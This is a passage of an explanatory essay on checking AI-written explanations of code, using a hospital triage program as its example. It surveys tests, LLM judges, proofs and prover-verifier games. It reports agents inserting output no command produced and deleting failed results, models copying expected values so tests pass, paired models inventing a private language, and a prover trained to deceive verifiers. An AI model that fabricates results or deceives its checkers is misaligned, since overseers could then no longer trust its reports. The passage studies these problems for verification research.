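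One of these was an omission. A function in a finance library stores a new value and returns the difference between it and the old one. The documentation didn't mention that the function returns the difference, so the model assumed it returned the new value, and the tests failed. Similarly, a description of the triage program might not mention blank blood-pressure fields. A test that expects the program to ask for the missing reading would fail if the program uses 120 instead. Such a test reveals the omission only if the test writer thinks of blank fields and the program does something unexpected with them.

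### Judging a summary sentence by sentence

Tests can be laborious to set up, so some researchers have a model judge each statement instead. Bae, Na and colleagues (2026), in *ReFEree*, split a summary into sentences and ask a model four questions about each:

- Does it get a name wrong?
- Does it get a type of data wrong?
- Does it misdescribe what the code does?
- Does it add something irrelevant or unsupported?

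The model receives the code and information about other parts of the project that the code uses directly. The final score is the share of judgements in which the model finds no problem.

Human raters scored the same summaries from 1 to 5. ReFEree's scores had an average correlation with theirs of 0.459 for Python and 0.480 for Java, where 1 is perfect agreement. The best earlier method reached 0.400 and 0.406. Without information about other parts of the project, ReFEree's correlations fell to 0.404 and 0.438.

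ReFEree agreed with the human labels on individual sentences about 93% of the time. That is weaker evidence of its accuracy if most sentences were free of any given kind of error, because a judge that never reported an error would also agree with the labels most of the time. The errors were also partly artificial, since Bae and colleagues had told ChatGPT to include at least one false sentence in every summary.

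The director should look at the flagged sentences rather than the score. A ten-sentence description that fails one of 40 questions scores 0.975, even if the flagged sentence gets the blood-pressure rule backwards. ReFEree doesn't check whether a description is complete. It also doesn't run any code, so the hospital would be relying on another opaque model. ReFEree could still help a programmer decide which sentences to test first.

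It can also flag statements that can't be tested. Before building the tool, Bae and colleagues examined 300 ordinary summaries from three models. About a third of the errors were irrelevant additions, such as claims about purpose or use that nobody could verify from the code. For the triage program, one such claim would be "Nurses rely on this routine during busy shifts."

### Rebuilding the program from its explanation

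Instead of testing each claim, the hospital could test whether the whole explanation is enough to recreate the program's behaviour. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis (2023), in *Assessing the Interpretability of Programmatic Policies with Large Language Models*, developed such a test to measure how easy programs are to interpret:

1. One model explains a program in ordinary language.
2. Another model checks the explanation for programming jargon, and asks for a new one if it finds any. This is meant to stop the explainer from passing on the code line by line.
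3. A further model, which sees only the explanation and a guide to the programming language, tries five times to rebuild the program.
4. Software compares how the original and rebuilt programs behave, and keeps the best match.

Bashir and colleagues tested explanations of 20 computer-written programs for playing a strategy game by rebuilding the programs from the explanations. The rebuilt programs chose the same action as the originals 94.0% of the time, compared with 73.3% for another program picked at random from the same set. They also got the same result against the same opponent in 84% of matches, compared with 42% for programs that a model wrote without any explanation, so the explanations contained useful information. When the researchers added useless code to make the originals harder to understand, the match in actions fell from 94.5% to 73.2%.

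If the behaviour matches, the explanation was sufficient for that model to reproduce it on the inputs the researchers compared. But the model may have supplied information the explanation left out. In the worked example, the original program has three instructions for training units, with the directions up, towards the enemy, and left. The printed explanation includes none of these directions, but the rebuilt program has all three. The model may have guessed them or taken them from examples in the guide. Either way, the explanation gets a full score despite omitting them.

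*Credo* (2026), which rebuilds programs from structured descriptions of them, acknowledges the same problem. The rebuilding model can draw on its own knowledge, so similar accuracy doesn't show that it has recreated the same program. If the explanation of the triage program gives no blood-pressure threshold, a model might still choose 180 because it has seen that number in medical guidelines. Comparing the result with a program written without the explanation, as Bashir and colleagues did, gives some idea of how much the model can guess.

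A guess by the rebuilding model hides an omission only when it matches what the program does. If the program treats a blank reading as 120 but the rebuilt version asks the nurse for a reading, the difference in behavior reveals the omission. The rebuilding test can therefore find omissions that a claim-by-claim check would miss, as long as the comparison includes callers with blank fields. A mismatch may also come from an error in the rebuilding, so someone still has to find its cause.

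Bashir and colleagues warn against training a model to score well on this test, because it might learn to write explanations that only another model can use. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), which studies explanations of neural networks' internal states, similarly reports that an explainer and a reconstructor trained together can develop a private language. Replacing the reconstructor with a separate reader reveals the problem. A hospital should therefore use a rebuilding model that was not trained with the explainer.

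### Testing the text that people read

A tool might test a list of structured claims, such as "threshold: 180", and then show the director a fluent paragraph that nobody has tested. The paragraph can be wrong even when the claims are correct. In *Decodable but Not Faithful*, a model labelled a program's running time correctly but wrongly described the program as adding up a list.

The researchers had trained the models so that a simple classifier could read the right labels from their internal states. Giving this part of the training up to 10,000 times more weight didn't improve the prose, because it had no direct effect on the words the models produced. The experiment shows that correct labels don't guarantee a correct paragraph. It can't show how often current models make such mistakes, because the researchers used versions of GPT-2, an early language model, and deliberately trained them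 on mismatched explanations.

The hospital should therefore split and test the final wording, after all editing. It could also reverse the order. *Viverra* (2026) first verifies conditions in the code, then turns them into English comments. Someone would still have to check that each comment means the same as its condition.

### Who should write the tests?

Most of these methods have a model write the tests, and a model that misread the code may also misread the claim. For example, an explainer that overlooked the cap on urgency for callers over 80 may write a test for claim B that uses a 40-year-old caller, and the test will pass. A model that can see the code may also copy the expected result from it, and the test will then pass whether or not the description is true.

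Models also make simple mistakes about the correct result. *From Candidate Admission to Task-Level Return* (2026) examines tests that models wrote alongside their own code. In 20 of 69 checks, the expected result differed from that of a reference program. According to the paper, such a disagreement doesn't by itself show which side is wrong, but sometimes this is obvious. For example, one function adds up the character codes of the capital letters in a text. For "woArBld" the answer is 131, from A and B, but the model's test expected 213, which includes the code for a capital R that isn't in the text.

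A mistaken test that passes gives false assurance, and nobody has a reason to investigate it. If it failed, somebody would waste time on it but would at least investigate. A person should therefore approve the tests before anyone relies on them.

The director can do part of this without reading code. A line such as "Woman, 52, headache: more urgent at 181 than at 180" is easy for a doctor to judge, and clinicians can add callers that the model left out. A programmer should then confirm that the test does what the line describes. The programmer can also check the test for claim B by changing the threshold from 180 to 200 in a copy of the program, which should make the test fail if it really tests that claim.

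*Guiding Human Validation of LLM-Generated Code via Verifiable Literate Programming* (Yuan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gives users a larger role. It translates code into structured English, mostly by fixed rules rather than by having a model summarize the code freely. A model then looks for places where this text may not match the user's request and generates questions for the user about them. For example, a user who asked only for two numbers to be combined might learn that the program averages them. Once the user approves the text, software searches for inputs that make the program violate the properties stated in the text.

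Yuan and colleagues studied about 200 bugs from each of two models and found that people could recognize 82–83% of them from the English text. Nearly half of these came from underspecified requests, so only someone who knew what the user wanted could settle them. Depending on the model and benchmark, the share of correct programs rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5% after users' answers and repairs. Most of these "users" were simulated by a language model that could see the correct program, which real users can't. In a smaller study with eight people and eight tasks, the final success rate fell between those of the simulated users with two different models.

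For the triage program, such a translation might read "If systolic pressure > 180, urgency = urgency + 1". A language model might describe what such code usually does instead of what this code does, but fixed rules can't make that mistake. They do copy the program's names, so a misleading name stays misleading in the translation. Calls to outside libraries are harder to translate, and Yuan and colleagues have a model word those. A full translation of 12,000 lines would be too long to read, so the hospital would use it mainly for the lines that determine whether an important claim is true.

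### Putting the results in the explanation

Some tools now put the results of running code directly in the document people read. In *Introducing Showboat and Rodney, so agents can demo what they’ve built*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) describes one such tool, Showboat, which an agent uses to build a document from notes and commands. When the agent adds a command, Showboat runs it and inserts the output below it, so the agent doesn't have to report the result in its own words. For claim B, the document could contain the command that runs the two callers, followed by the urgency levels the program returned.

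In *Linear walkthroughs*, Willison also used Showboat to understand a presentation app that Claude had written for him and whose code he had never read. He told Claude to insert code excerpts with commands that print parts of a file, so that it couldn't miscopy them. He found the guide clear and learned a lot from it. But Claude wrote the commentary around the excerpts, and Showboat doesn't check whether that commentary describes the code correctly.

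Agents can also get around the tool. Willison has seen them edit the document directly, so it could contain output that no command produced. Showboat can rerun all the commands and compare the results, which should expose invented output. It also records the output of commands that fail, but according to its help text on pkg.go.dev, the agent can remove the latest entry. A document that shows only passing tests may therefore omit some that failed. The hospital could prevent both problems by having separate software run the approved tests and write the results where the agent can't change them.

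*Assay* (2026) keeps stricter records. It stores each claim with the command that ran, whether the command succeeded, and a fingerprint of the full output, and it never discards a failure. It also stores a fingerprint of the code that the claim concerns, so the claim becomes stale if that code changes. A programmer who later changed the blood-pressure threshold to 170 would have to rerun the test for claim B before the director could rely on the claim.

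## Can explanations come with proofs or be trained to be checkable?

Testing the triage program on invented callers can't establish that it never recommends homeopathy, however many callers the hospital tries. A proof could, because it covers every possible caller. A language model may have to write the proof, but nobody has to trust the model if a simple, reliable tool can check the proof.

### Proofs from an untrusted author

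This arrangement comes from research on operating systems. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, wanted a kernel, the core of an operating system, to run programs from unknown sources safely. George Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), explained the method in more detail. The supplier of a program attaches a proof that the program obeys a safety policy, for example that it reads only permitted parts of memory. The method has four steps:

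1. The user of the program publishes the policy.
2. The supplier writes the program and a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. The user's own software works through the program and computes a formula called the *verification condition*. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy.
4. A *proof checker* confirms that each step of the proof follows from accepted rules and that the proof ends with this formula.

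The user computes the formula from the program that will run, so the supplier can't substitute a proof about a different program. Necula notes that tampering with the program or the proof usually makes the check fail. If the check still succeeds, the altered program is also safe.

Finding a proof can be very hard, but checking one only requires following simple rules. A basic version of the checker Necula used takes only a couple of pages of code. The hospital's programmer could read that in an hour, but couldn't read the triage program that quickly, and reading a neural network would be useless.

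The supplier has to do the hard work, such as finding an *invariant* for a loop, which is a statement that stays true each time the loop repeats. Necula doubted that this way of producing proofs would scale to programs of realistic size and hoped compilers would generate the proofs instead. Language models can now also attempt this work.

### Claim A as a formula

To prove claim A, that the program never recommends homeopathy, someone first has to turn it into a formula. Let $X$ be the set of everything a nurse could enter, $P(x)$ the set of sentences the program returns for the entry $x$, and $H$ the set of sentences that recommend homeopathy. Claim A then becomes

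$$\forall x\in X:\quad P(x)\cap H=\varnothing,$$

which means that for every possible entry, none of the returned sentences recommends homeopathy.

Suppose that the program is meant to take all its advice from a list $L$ of 300 sentences. The claim then follows from two simpler ones, that the program returns only sentences from $L$ and that no sentence in $L$ recommends homeopathy. A pharmacist can settle the latter by reading the list. The former is about the code, and it needs a proof. If one rule returns sentence 17 to callers under 30 and sentence 42 to everybody else, the verification condition for that rule is

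$$(\text{age}<30\Rightarrow s_{17}\in L)\;\wedge\;(\text{age}\ge 30\Rightarrow s_{42}\in L).$$

This is easy to prove, since both sentences are on the list. A proof for the whole program would combine many steps like this one.

The model that writes the program can also make the proof easier. Necula suggests inserting run-time checks wherever a property would otherwise be hard to prove. The triage program could check that each sentence is in $L$ just before displaying it, and tell the nurse to call a doctor if it isn't. The proof then has to cover only this check and show that the program cannot display advice any other way.

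Once the checker accepts the proof, the director no longer has to trust the models that wrote the program, the explanation or the proof. Apart from the usual compiler and hardware, the trusted base for claim A still includes:

- **The proof checker.** A bug in it could let an invalid proof through.
- **The model of the programming language.** The software that computes the verification condition relies on a mathematical description of what each instruction does. If this description is wrong, a valid proof may not apply to the real program. Necula's own example leaves out what happens when a sum is too large for the computer to store.
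- **The match between the formula and what the director means.** If someone defines $H$ as all sentences that contain the word "homeopathic", the program could tell callers to take "arnica 30C" and the proof would still be valid. If $X$ leaves out entries with blank fields, the proof doesn't cover them. A program that crashes on every call also satisfies the formula, because it never recommends anything.

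Unlike a long explanation, this list doesn't grow with the program. But no proof can remove the last item, because the director's intent isn't a mathematical object.

### Why no tool can decide every claim

No tool can take any program and any claim about its behaviour and always report correctly whether the claim is true. This follows from *Rice's theorem*, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. For any nontrivial property of what programs compute, no procedure can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has that property. The trivial properties are those that all programs have or that none have.

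No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it ever recommends homeopathy. If one could, we could use it to find out whether any program $Q$ finishes. We would write a new program that runs $Q$, discards its output, and then recommends arnica 30C, a homeopathic remedy. The new program recommends homeopathy exactly when $Q$ finishes, so the procedure would also decide whether $Q$ finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that for all programs.

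The theorem does not rule out proving claim A about one particular program. The triage program can be much simpler than the worst cases the theorem covers, especially if it handles each call in a fixed number of steps. A tool can also give correct answers for many programs if it is allowed to answer "unknown" for the rest. Necula's checker only has to decide whether a given proof is valid, which is always possible, rather than whether the claim is true. But the director can't conclude that a claim is false because nobody can find a proof.

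In practice, finding proofs is a bigger obstacle than the theorem. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, gave three models 500 correct C programs averaging about 32 lines. The models wrote formal statements of what each program does, and a standard tool, Frama-C, tried to prove them.

| Structure of the program | Share of attempts that ended in a proof |
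|---|---|
| No branches or loops | 61.1% |
| Branches but no loops | 61.6% |
| Loops, but none inside another | 17.7% |
| Loops inside loops | 5.2% |

These figures probably understate what current models can do. The researchers turned off the models' reasoning modes, gave them one attempt, and stopped the tool after 30 seconds. The models also had to describe each program's whole result, whereas claim A only rules out one kind of advice. But the decline is a good reason to ask for programs with few loops if someone will have to prove things about them.

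### The formula needs an explanation too

The director, who is a doctor, can't read the formula or the code. If a language model translates the formula into English, the director is relying on an explainer again. The proof shows that the formula is true of the program, but not that the English sentence means the same thing.

This is still an improvement, because a formula may be one line long while the program has 12,000 lines. A programmer could check the translation, but formulas can be hard to read. *STL* (2023) reports experiments in which people judged specifications in temporal logic, a notation for what must hold over time. It concludes that such specifications are not inherently easy to interpret and that experts overestimate how easy they are.

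In the experiment by Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, programmers accepted about half of the incorrect assertions they saw. In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud while judging assertions. They did better when they could compare an assertion with the function's description clause by clause. They relied on intuition in 12 of 50 judgements, and seven of those were wrong.

*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a formal statement that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". The statement is for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It requires everything in the result to appear in both lists, with no duplicates. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because the statement doesn't require the result to include *every* shared element. An automated test that replaced correct outputs with wrong ones exposed the gap.

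Lahiri uses the term *intent formalization* for translating what a user wants into statements that software can check. He argues that only the user can say whether such a statement is right. *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts* (2025) concludes that no formal guarantee is possible if the intention exists only in the user's mind. The problem is slightly easier for an explanation, because the director can compare the formula with an English sentence.

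### How often do formulas match the English?

In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) measured how well models turn English into formulas. They gave six models 581 problems from programming contests and asked for formal statements of which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. They tested the statements on known examples, including inputs that contestants had designed to break one another's programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8% of the problems right, and the other leading models got 51.1% to 57.8%. Some statements left out assumptions about the input, and others accepted wrong outputs or rejected correct ones.

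The models often failed on problems they could write correct code for. Asking a model to judge the statements was also risky because it missed 26% of the failures that the tests caught. These figures date from May 2026, and newer models may do better.

Faults in a program can also mislead the model that writes the formula. Wang and colleagues gave models 903 faulty programs and their requirements, without mentioning that the code was wrong. A formula that matched a program's requirements should have been impossible to prove, because the program didn't meet them. The models wrote such a formula for only about a quarter of the programs. Frama-C proved 33 of GPT-5.5's formulas, of which six were too weak to expose the fault and 27 had copied the fault from the code.

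A formula that describes a program's faulty rule is still true of the program, so an accurate English translation of it would be a faithful explanation. But the translation could describe the intended rule instead. Suppose the triage program lowers the urgency level when blood pressure exceeds 180. A tool could prove a formula that correctly describes this, but show the director the proof beside a false sentence: "The program raises the urgency level when blood pressure exceeds 180."

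### Translating the formula without seeing the claim

To catch such mismatches, *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) has one model translate the formula into English without seeing the original requirement, then has a second model compare the translation with that requirement. Otherwise, a translator that had read "sort a list" might describe the formula as sorting, even though the formula doesn't require the output to contain the same items as the input.

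The researchers tested their tool on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal statements in four formal languages. For Dafny, its accuracy was 93.1%, with matching and mismatched pairs weighted equally. A single model that saw both texts at once scored 84.0%, or 88.9% when given the same list of possible mismatches and harmless differences. When the translator could see the requirement, the tool missed more mismatches in all four languages. The set included 182 Dafny programs whose formal statements didn't match their requirements, and the Dafny verifier accepted all of them.

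On the Dafny pairs, the tool caught 94.5% of the mismatches and wrongly flagged about 8% of the matching pairs. If a description contained 100 proved claims, five of them mistranslated, a tool with these rates would flag about 13 claims, few enough for a programmer to go through. Eight of those would be false alarms, and on average 0.3 mistranslated claims would go unflagged.

The benefit may shrink as models improve. In a version where the second model also saw the formula, the strongest model tested did about as well in a single step with the same list. Amster and colleagues also tested only short statements, and the definition of "homeopathy" or "urgent" in a real program could be several pages long.

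### Comparing two formulas

A *solver*, software that can often determine whether two formulas are equivalent, can do part of the comparison. In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) turned 227 Texas traffic and wildlife rules into formulas, translated the formulas back into English, and turned that English into formulas again. A solver then compared the first formula with the last. After repairs, a separate language model compared the original rules with their English translations. It found 1.4 to 2.5 times as much change in meaning for rules whose formulas still disagreed as for rules whose formulas agreed.

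Agreement between the first and last formulas doesn't guarantee that they are correct, as Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge. If a model turns "never recommends homeopathy" into a formula about the word "homeopathic", the English translation may describe that formula faithfully, and translating the English back will then produce a matching formula.

Asking for many formulas and choosing the most common one doesn't solve this either, because models repeat their mistakes. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*, asked a model 30 times to formalize the task of finding the last number in a list that is smaller than the number before it, or returning −1 if there is none. Eight of the formulas made the same mistake, which allowed −1 as an answer for every list, and only five were correct.

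One proposed remedy is to have the model write the formula in two languages designed to break the task up differently. The method accepts a formula only if a solver proves that the two versions are equivalent. On one set of tasks, the accepted formulas that allowed all the correct outputs rejected 98.6% of faulty programs, compared with 92.8% for the best alternative. But the method accepted a formula for only 29.8% of those tasks, and for 8.8% of a harder set. Even on the easier set, only 44% to 69% of the accepted formulas passed every test, depending on the model.

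A disagreement between formulas might be more useful to the hospital than a formula itself. One task in the study didn't specify what should happen if a word was empty. Most formulas in one language required the answer "false" in that case, while all those in the other required "true". A similar disagreement about a blank blood-pressure field would give the director a specific question to answer.

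The director can answer such questions without reading a formula. Lahiri describes TiCoder, a system that looks for inputs on which candidate programs give different outputs and asks the user whether a proposed output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84%. The hospital could choose between formulas the same way, for example by asking the director whether recommending arnica 30C should count as violating claim A. The answers would settle only the cases that someone thought to ask about, but they would come from the director, whose meaning the formula should capture.

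### Training a model to write checkable solutions

Many useful statements will never have a formal proof. For these, researchers have tried to train models to write arguments that a weaker reader can check. In a *prover-verifier game*, a *prover* model writes solutions, and a weaker *verifier* model estimates whether each one is correct.

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school mathematics problems. They wanted the prover and verifier to have two properties:

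- *Completeness:* for every problem, the honest prover writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- *Soundness:* the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even if a prover of the same kind wrote it to deceive the verifier.

Completeness requires that the honest prover's solution $h(x)$ to problem $x$ is correct and that the verifier gives it a score of $v(x,h(x))=1$. Soundness requires a score of $v(x,z)=0$ for every incorrect solution $z$ that such a prover could produce. A verifier that accepts every solution would meet the score requirement for completeness but fail soundness, and one that rejects every solution would do the reverse.

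The training alternates between the two models. The verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers. The prover then practises in two roles, earning a reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier when it is "helpful" and for incorrect solutions that convince the verifier when it is "sneaky". The verifier then trains again on solutions from all the rounds so far. It has to learn to catch the sneaky prover's subtle mistakes, and the helpful prover has to write solutions that the verifier can tell apart from the sneaky ones.

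People with limited time also judged the solutions. As training went on, they judged the honest prover's solutions more accurately, even though the verifier in training was a small model rather than a person. They judged the deceptive prover's solutions less accurately. The method therefore also produces a model that is better at deceiving people, so anyone who uses the model needs to be sure which role it is playing.

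The honest prover also solved fewer problems, about 60% compared with about 80% for a model trained only to give correct answers. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss a *legibility tax*. But training only for correct answers made the solutions harder for people to check.

The verifier is a neural network, so neither property holds perfectly. Kirchner and colleagues could test soundness only against a limited range of attacks. Unlike a proof checker, which accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules, a trained verifier may accept a new kind of misleading solution. A director who believed an explanation because the verifier accepted it would still be trusting an opaque model. The method is more promising if it makes explanations clear enough for a programmer to check against the code.

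### Separating the answer from its explanation

In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) tried to avoid the loss of accuracy by dividing the prover's job between two models. They trained a *solver* only to get the right answer, then left it unchanged. A *translator* rewrites the solver's solution in a form the verifier can check. In its honest role, the translator has to keep the solver's answer. In its deceptive role, it receives the correct answer and has to argue convincingly for a different one.

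| Model | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Original model, before training | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Translator | 56.9% |
| Prover trained by a method like the older one | 22.3% |

The translator's accuracy follows almost directly from the design, since the translator kept the solver's answer on 99.8% of the test problems. The older method did much worse here than in the original study, and separating the two jobs may not be the only reason the new method did better. Kim and Lee mention that the prover in their version of the older method could not reason before writing its solution, which may also have lowered its score.

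Kim and Lee observed that the translator's solutions became shorter and more structured, but no human readers took part, so it is unknown whether people find them easier to check. The experiment also used small, old models and only school mathematics.

A translation counted as faithful if its final answer matched the solver's. This requirement is much weaker than the one a faithful explanation has to meet, because the translator could replace all the solver's reasoning and still pass. The translator also has to keep the solver's wrong answers, which made up 43% of the total. The verifier is supposed to catch those.

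The triage service already divides the work this way. The program sets the urgency of each call, and training the explainer to write more clearly can't make those decisions worse. But checking that the explainer's final answer matches the program's would be a poor test of an explanation of code. An explainer could correctly report that a 52-year-old caller gets the highest urgency level but attribute this to her blood pressure when the program had based it on her chest pain. The director would then expect the wrong result for a caller with high blood pressure and no chest pain.

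Training an explainer in this way would instead require many claims about programs, each known to be true or false. Proofs, tests and deliberate changes to code could supply them. For example, the honest explainer might have to convince the verifier that a changed program lowers the urgency level above 180, while the deceptive one argues that the program raises it. The verifier could ask for line numbers and check the code before deciding. The reward would still have to account for omissions as well as false claims.
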